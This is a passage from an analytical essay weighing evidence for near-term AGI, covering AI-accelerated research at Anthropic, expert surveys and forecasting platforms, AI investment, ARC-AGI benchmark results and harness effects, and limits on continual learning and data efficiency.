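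METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

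Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on internal models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped their findings.

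RSI in these titles stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then improves its successor even faster. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full RSI less than a year away. He writes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

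A year of progress at about twice the old rate could be the start of a self-sustaining loop, in which each new model speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of further gains slows it down. It could also be a one-time gain from automating most of the programming. Anthropic's index should rise faster again in 2027 if a loop has started, and keep rising at about its present pace if the gain was one-time.

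## Expert surveys, forecasts and investment as evidence

Supporters of the trajectory claim also point to how soon researchers expect AGI and how much money companies are spending on AI. This evidence is indirect. Researchers have seen the same charts of computing power and test scores as everyone else, so when they predict AGI sooner, they may only be repeating what the charts show. Their predictions are additional evidence if they also draw on knowledge that isn't in the charts, such as experience with unreleased models or years of seeing promising methods fail.

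### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which went to about 20,000 people, of whom 15 percent responded. The survey asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A separate question asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called full automation of labour.

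Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 50 percent. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the dates for the latest round.

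| Fieldwork | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. But AI Impacts did not publish the fourth round until September 2026, and the respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any later model.

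The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but in the latest round the date for all occupations, 2098, is 56 years later than the date for all tasks, 2042. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so different kinds of respondents can't explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment, but the question told respondents to ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but suggest that some people may have thought about adoption anyway, or that thinking about particular jobs changed their answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. A sceptic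 can cite the later date as the experts' forecast with about as much justification as an enthusiast can cite the earlier one.

Even the HLMI date depends on how the researchers ask for it. In 2023, people who gave a year for each probability reached 50 percent at 2040, while those who gave a probability for each of several years reached it at 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to the answers and averaging them also takes judgement. The change between surveys is more trustworthy than any single date because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical. Even the 2023 group with the later date expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 sample had.

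The cause of that movement is less clear. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date came 13 years closer, but the dates for 32 specific tasks came only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, which left less room for change. But the pattern would also fit a general change of mood after ChatGPT and GPT-4, with little new thought about what machines still had to learn.

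Critics often suspect that enthusiasts are more likely to answer surveys about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitations described the topic only vaguely, that respondents were paid, and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond. This group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall forecast earlier. Portfolio adds that the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less. These are good answers to the concern about who responded, but they don't address the earlier choice to work on AI, which people are probably more likely to make if they expect it to succeed.

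### Forecasting panels, Metaculus and AI 2027

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The institute puts the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The eighth round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked about AGI under a demanding definition that required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

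The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote 2050 without that condition. The typical expert gave roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), and the chance reaches 50 percent only after that year.

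The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which is slightly different from what will happen. The institute had this problem in its first report, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. The report originally presented one result as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. An update to *Introducing LEAP* records that, after a reader's criticism, the institute reworded the result to say that the average expert thought 23 percent of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain of slow progress could have given the same answer by expecting some colleagues to disagree.

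Metaculus, a website that combines probabilities submitted by anyone, gives much earlier dates. Its main AGI question requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. An easier question, about "weakly general" AI, includes a shorter Turing test, school mathematics and an old Atari game. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind shortened from about 50 years to about five.

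The forecast dates have since moved later. At the end of 2024, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds of meeting the harder criteria by 2031. In July 2026 the site's median was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. The forecasts therefore put AGI a little over six years away both times, despite a year and a half of rapid progress on benchmarks. The date for the easier question also moved later, to August 2028. Both questions require someone to run specific tests, some of which have little commercial value, so a delay could partly reflect a lack of interest in running them.

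*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The year in the title was earlier than most of the writers' own central estimates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives Lifland's as around 2031. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, now forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

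In December 2025 a new version of their model put full automation of coding about three years later than the previous version. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, made the dates slightly earlier again. Frequent revision is good practice for forecasters, but changes this large within a few months mean that the date depends heavily on the model. The original version of the model also used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing the Automated Coder would need, so it isn't independent confirmation of METR's trend.

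Sarma and colleagues think that agreement between surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power strengthens the case for earlier dates. It would if the methods were independent, but survey respondents read about new AI models, Metaculus forecasters read the surveys, and all of them can look at METR's chart.

### Doubts about scaling, and shorter forecasts

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the report of its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

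The panel didn't ask for a date, although critics of the trajectory claim, who often quote this figure, sometimes treat it as proof that experts don't expect AGI soon. Someone can think that larger versions of current models will fall short and still expect researchers to find what is missing within ten years. Ilya Sutskever holds almost exactly this view. The AI Impacts question allows any method, including ones nobody has invented, so its forecast dates can get earlier while most researchers continue to doubt scaling.

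Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, and asked them about both. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results in Romanian. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

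| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI exist? | it already does | 22.3% |
| | within two years | 24.3% |
| | in three to five years | 19.4% |
| | it is impossible | 3.9% |
| What does it require? | a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| | current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| | current methods might be enough | 26.2% |

In total, 66 percent thought that AGI existed or would exist within five years, and 52.4 percent thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so at least 18 percent of respondents held both opinions.

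Opinion may have moved towards current methods since the AAAI survey. The evidence for this is weak, because the two surveys used different questions and different respondents, and even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed. A researcher who doubted in 2024 that larger text predictors would be enough might have a different view of models that also learn by reinforcement and use tools.

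The AAAI result counts against the strong version of the argument's fourth premise, which relies only on scaling up present systems. If AGI also needs new ideas, forecasting its date partly means guessing when someone will have them, which Armstrong and Sotala considered much harder than predicting steady engineering.

### Investment as an implicit forecast

Some people give more weight to investment than to stated opinions. Sarma and colleagues describe capital investment as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

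Revenue has also grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) was over $20 billion in 2025. Axios put it near $70 billion in September 2026, citing unnamed sources. In August, Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In October, Anthropic filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing. Mowshowitz notes that many numbers in it were still blank, including the share price, and that the company's message to investors differed from what it says elsewhere. A prospectus is usually better evidence of what a company believes than an interview, because investors can sue over false statements in it.

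The people spending these sums don't necessarily expect AGI. If the equipment lasts five years, $725 billion of it costs $145 billion a year, before electricity, staff or profit. The reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic already total about $135 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the two companies don't pass all their income to the four companies buying the equipment, which also use it for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. But it suggests that continued growth in demand for AI products could justify much of the spending, even without AGI. Mowshowitz also mentions a new $63 billion debt deal to supply Anthropic with Google's AI chips. Lenders receive only interest and repayment however capable the models become, so they are betting mainly that Anthropic will stay solvent.

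Shareholders can profit from AGI, but a high share price doesn't show how likely they think it is. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose an investor thinks the company has a 10 percent chance of being worth $20 trillion, discounted to today's money, and a 90 percent chance of being worth nothing. The expected value is $2 trillion, so the investor should buy at that valuation even though they think the company will probably fail.

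Other markets may support a different conclusion. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that an expectation of transformative AI should raise long-term interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die. Rates at the time were too low to suggest that bond investors expected either. Those investors could have been wrong or might not have thought about AGI, but the same is true of investors in AI companies.

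The main objection to using investment as evidence is that it is circular. Executives predict AGI while raising money to build it, investors rely partly on those predictions, and other people then cite the investment as confirmation. A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies need to raise "another $20 billion every year", and that the key to doing so was managing investor expectations. The leaders of these companies do expect much faster progress than most specialists. Sarma and colleagues report that some place AGI one to four years away, whereas Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects far less progress than the leaders do. (A forecast that attracts money can also help to bring about the growth it predicts.)

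The best reply is that company leaders see results months before anyone else and lose a lot of money if they buy too many chips. Their orders are therefore good evidence about demand over the next two or three years, but not about whether AI will acquire abilities that no model has yet. The spending is also the main cause of the growth in training compute, so anyone who has already used that growth to support the argument's first premise should not count the spending as separate evidence.

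### How good have the forecasts been?

Nobody can check an AGI forecast until AGI arrives, but forecasters have also predicted narrower milestones. Several of their dates were much too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about future risks and technologies, and it later compared their answers with events (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

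Even a good forecaster will sometimes be surprised, since events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey also seem to have badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Grace and colleagues found that they expected AI to need 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems publishable in the top mathematics journals. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in every dimension. Mowshowitz thought the result might merit a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. If mathematicians confirm the proof, the forecast was almost two decades too late.

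That these forecasts for mathematics were too late is only weak evidence that the same people's AGI forecasts are too, because mathematics is an unusually favourable case in which software can often check the answers. The same respondents expected it to be 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house, and progress in mathematics gives no reason to think that estimate was too long. HLMI requires AI to be capable of every task, so its arrival date depends on the task that takes longest to achieve.

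Bolder forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take just over three years and happen in the spring of 2028. This is a fairly good result for an aggressive forecast, although the forecasters graded their own predictions and the hardest ones were for later years.

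If people who expect AGI soon had predicted recent progress better than people who don't, that would be some reason to trust their longer-term forecasts. Epoch AI compared the two groups using a survey of predictions for 2025. People who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, can largely agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether those scores will lead to automated research.

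## The objection that systems do not learn as people do

The fourth premise of the argument is that continued progress will supply every ability AGI requires. Critics who reject it often point to differences between how people and AI systems learn. People can learn an unfamiliar game in a few minutes and a new job in a few months, and they retain much of what they have learned. An LLM acquires almost all of its information during training, from far more text than anyone could read, and its parameters normally stay the same afterwards.

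### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet made this objection precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. He measures that efficiency relative to the knowledge the system starts with, the practice it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from the practised ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

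Suppose one program reaches expert level at a card game after 50 practice games and another after 50 million. They would be evenly matched, so a spectator couldn't tell which had needed less practice. If a rule then changed, the first program might recover after a few dozen games, while the second might need millions.

Chollet warns that a system with unlimited priors or experience can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still barely generalise. A model that has read every published bar exam, for example, may pass the next one because most of the questions resemble old ones. Passing wouldn't show how the model handles a question unlike any it has read.

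*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Under OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its skills. If nearly all paid work resembled something in the training data, an inefficient learner could do that work. Chollet's distinction matters most for new work, including research.

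### Puzzles that resist memorisation

To measure this efficiency, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now maintains it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to keep only the largest shape and colour it red. Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another.

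The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions. The last column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 22 November 2026.

| Version | What it tests | Typical human time | Early AI result | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | finding a rule from a few examples | 30 seconds | about 20%, contest winner, 2020 | 98.5% |
| 2 (March 2025) | combining several rules or steps | 5 minutes | 24%, contest winner, 2025 | 95.8% |
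| 3 (March 2026) | learning a game without instructions | 8 minutes | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |

The 2020 winner tried a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations, which is not what Chollet meant by intelligence. Language models did worse. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet recalled that their scores had risen only from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. Over those years, models had grown enormously and improved on almost every other test.

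In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent on the ARC-AGI puzzles and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles, but ARC Prize still saw an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. Critics of scaling had been right that larger text predictors wouldn't solve the puzzles, but a change of method quickly did. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

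High scores on versions 1 and 2 have since become harder to interpret. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers with software, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The hidden test puzzles may then closely resemble ones the model was trained on. ARC Prize suspects that this has happened, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of plain numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

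### Games without instructions

Version 3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

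The score for each level depends on how many moves the model needs compared with a typical person who finished the level. The ratio of the person's moves to the model's is squared, so a model that takes twice as many moves gets 25 percent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. A model could score 62.7 percent by finishing every level with about 26 percent more moves than the typical person, or by playing efficiently but failing some levels, so the score isn't the share of games it finished.

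ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public and says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that an average person finishes them all. OpenAI later estimated from the play logs that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

The four leading models that ARC Prize tested at launch scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. *DiG-bench* (2026) found that part of the difficulty may have been seeing the games rather than learning them. It rebuilt the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on version 3, cleared every level. The text versions did not match the originals exactly because some of the original logic was spatial. ARC Prize doubts that perception was the obstacle, since Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent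 on one game when outside researchers gave it a specially designed harness. It stayed at zero on another game with the same harness.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a different one.

### What the harness gap means

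A harness determines what a model can remember between moves. With the standard harness, the model sees its earlier replies, including any notes it wrote in them, but not its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) complains that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

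Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. ARC Prize now publishes results with both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter", which uses the developer's own memory features.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that remembering earlier work helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness at its highest reasoning effort, but 96.7 percent with the adapter, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

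TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement in two months. But the adapter behind the 99.9 percent score is closer to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment before, so that score is arguably the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize considers the standard harness fair too, because it expects a future AGI to decide for itself what to write down.

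On the latest list, GPT-6.2 scores 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7. These are probably adapter scores, since GPT-6 is also listed at 99.95 percent. But an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 94.5 percent on version 1 and 78.1 on version 2, scored only 5.8 on version 3, so skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee the ability to learn by playing.

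### How far ARC-AGI-3 answers Chollet

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a comment on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark".

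This is strong evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what they have practised. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists generalisation and data efficiency among six problems on which, it claims, LLMs have made no progress. That claim is hard to reconcile with a model that learns an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, objects that a large network can't change its structure to suit a problem, so it never becomes a decision tree when one would work better. But when Astra could run code in another harness, it wrote a maze solver, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols as it met them. Astra could write programs with the structure the game needed, even though its network didn't change.

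Counting moves covers only part of Chollet's definition, though, because it measures how much experience Astra needed inside the game and leaves out the trillions of tokens it had processed beforehand. People also bring years of experience to the games, often including other video games, but nobody has measured the two kinds of preparation on a common scale. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. Astra was much less cost-efficient than people. Its best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished.

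ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems outside games, and the foundation wants its next benchmarks to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had already warned that Chollet's approach could measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A proponent of the trajectory claim can fairly complain that each test seems to stop counting once a machine passes it. ARC Prize answers that it always meant its benchmarks to locate the remaining gap between AI and people, so they have to change as the gap does. Version 1 remained hard for language models for nearly five years and version 3 for less than six months, which is at least consistent with a shrinking gap.

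### Why a model's parameters stay fixed

Playing a game does not change Astra's parameters. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes Astra's self-learning as present "for one session". A person who had played for an hour would be better at the next game in the series a month later. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill in this way without losing what one already knew.

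Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but training on new material alone tends to damage old abilities. For example, suppose a very small network has two parameters, a and b, and outputs a times the first input plus b times the second. It has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and both parameters equal 1. The developer now trains it on one new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, b doesn't affect the error and stays at 1, while a rises to 3. The network now gets the new fact right but answers 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1). The values a = 3 and b = −1 would satisfy both facts, but training on the new one alone doesn't reach them.

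The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, when a network that had learned to add one to a number quickly lost the skill while learning to add two. Researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old material into the new training largely prevents it, but this is expensive at the scale of an LLM. Companies also have practical reasons not to keep training a model after release. Millions of customers share the same parameters, so a company that trained on one customer's documents might reveal them to another. It would also have to repeat its safety tests whenever the model changed.

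Developers use several substitutes for human learning. Within one conversation, a model can learn from its context window, the text it can take in at once. A window of a million tokens is generous for one task, but the words an employee reads and hears, at 30,000 a day, would fill it in about five weeks. For longer periods, software can save notes and retrieve them when they seem relevant. This works well for facts and decisions but less well for things people can't easily put into words, such as a sense of which of a client's complaints are serious. Companies also release retrained models every few months, but these learn what the company chose to teach them rather than what a particular customer's copy found out in use.

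### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay that AI's lack of continual learning was the main reason companies couldn't replace most office workers with it. He had spent about 100 hours trying to get LLMs to help with tasks such as editing transcripts and choosing clips for his show. The models were often passable on the first attempt, but they didn't improve with feedback as an employee would. He thought people are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for building up context, examining their failures and finding small efficiencies as they practise.

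Patel compared written instructions to a saxophone lesson in which a student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched the instrument, reads the notes and tries to play. No set of notes, however detailed, would produce a good player.

The strongest reply is that many jobs may not need this kind of learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that broad training and long contexts might be enough without it. In programming, much of what an employee learns over six months is already written in the code, which a model can read in minutes. AI companies' revenue also shows that customers will pay a great deal for systems that don't learn on the job. However, METR's test on its own software gives Patel some support, because the AI agents performed like outside contractors,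 who were much slower than the regular maintainers. Reading the code evidently didn't teach the contractors everything the maintainers knew.

Patel still thinks AGI is possible. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does, and in December 2025 he guessed that human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years. He also expected its effects to be sudden, because copies of one model could work in every occupation and pool what they learned. If he is right, forecasters can learn little from present trends about when that will happen.

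### Attempts to make learning last

Researchers have made some progress on catastrophic forgetting. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few that were most specific to each new fact. The model's score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent after ordinary training on new facts, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

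*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, published by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues in January 2026, builds on models' ability to learn well within a context window. The researchers show one copy of a model an example of how to do a task, while a second copy attempts the task without the example. They then train the second copy to match the first copy's output probabilities, which moves what the model learned from the example into its parameters. Because the second copy practises on its own answers, its other behaviour changes less than if it imitated an expert's text. A single model learned several skills one after another this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

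Both results weaken the claim that LLMs must have fixed parameters. But the experiments gave models carefully chosen facts or demonstrations. An employee has to decide which of the day's events are worth learning from, often without being told what the right action would have been, and has to keep doing so for years. A method that loses 11 percent of old knowledge in one round of learning would lose about 69 percent after ten rounds if the losses compounded. Patel expected companies to announce something called continual learning during 2026, but thought the first versions would fall far short of human ability, much as GPT-3 showed that models could learn from examples in the prompt years before they could do so dependably.

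### How much should missing memory count?

Hendrycks and colleagues used human psychology to build a test that gives equal weight to ten abilities, including long-term memory storage. The models' scores are uneven across those abilities.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
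| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30 percent instead of 10, and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 44, and no model without lasting memory could score above 70.

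A more basic criticism is that adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. A system with perfect mathematics and no lasting memory can't use the mathematics to remember a client. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati recalculated the scores with averages that penalise unevenness to varying degrees, and GPT-5 got about 24 percent. With the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then tie, so the geometric mean is too harsh for measuring progress. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system scoring 90 percent with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The ten separate scores are therefore more informative than the total.

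### A child's words and a model's tokens

Critics also compare how much language people and models need. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words, or roughly 130 million tokens, by the age of 13. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over 10,000 times as many. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion, which a child would take about 1.5 million years to encounter at the usual rate.

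Llama 3 learned more than a 13-year-old does, since besides language it absorbed a good deal of law, chemistry and programming, and text in many languages. Learning grammar alone takes much less text. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the winning entry trained on at most 100 million words, though it went through them many times, and still beat some models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests. Children also have help that text predictors lack, since they see and touch the things people talk about, and adults respond to what they say.

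Defenders of LLMs reply that evolution shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, so pretraining may correspond to evolution as well as childhood. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point for learning. On this view, the fair comparison begins after pretraining. A trained model can often pick up a new format or a made-up word from a handful of examples in its prompt, and developers can adapt it to a specialised task with a few thousand more examples.

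The reply is partly right, but the human genome limits how much evolution can have supplied. The genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, or 750 megabytes in total. The parameters of a model of Chinchilla's size take up around 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have given children anything like the stored knowledge of a trained LLM. It could have given them a better way of learning, and if it did, AI developers still have to find one or make up for the lack of one with more data.

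Sutskever bases that conclusion on skills too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. In his November 2025 interview, he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and goes on to have the better career. He thought current models were like the first student, only more so. LeCun makes a similar comparison with teenagers learning to drive. Astra's results on the ARC games weaken this argument for problems a person can learn in about eight minutes. But programming and driving take people months of practice, and no ARC game tests learning over such a long period.

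## The objection that systems lack an understanding of the world

Some critics of the fourth premise think LLMs have a deeper problem, a poor grasp of the world, which might remain even if they kept learning after release. They argue that a model trained on text learns how people write about the world rather than how it works, and that it will fail in situations nobody has described. Yann LeCun thinks LLMs lack a learned model of the physical world. Gary Marcus thinks they lack explicit rules and symbols, and the linguist Emily Bender thinks they lack a connection between words and the things they refer to.

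### LeCun's case against text predictors

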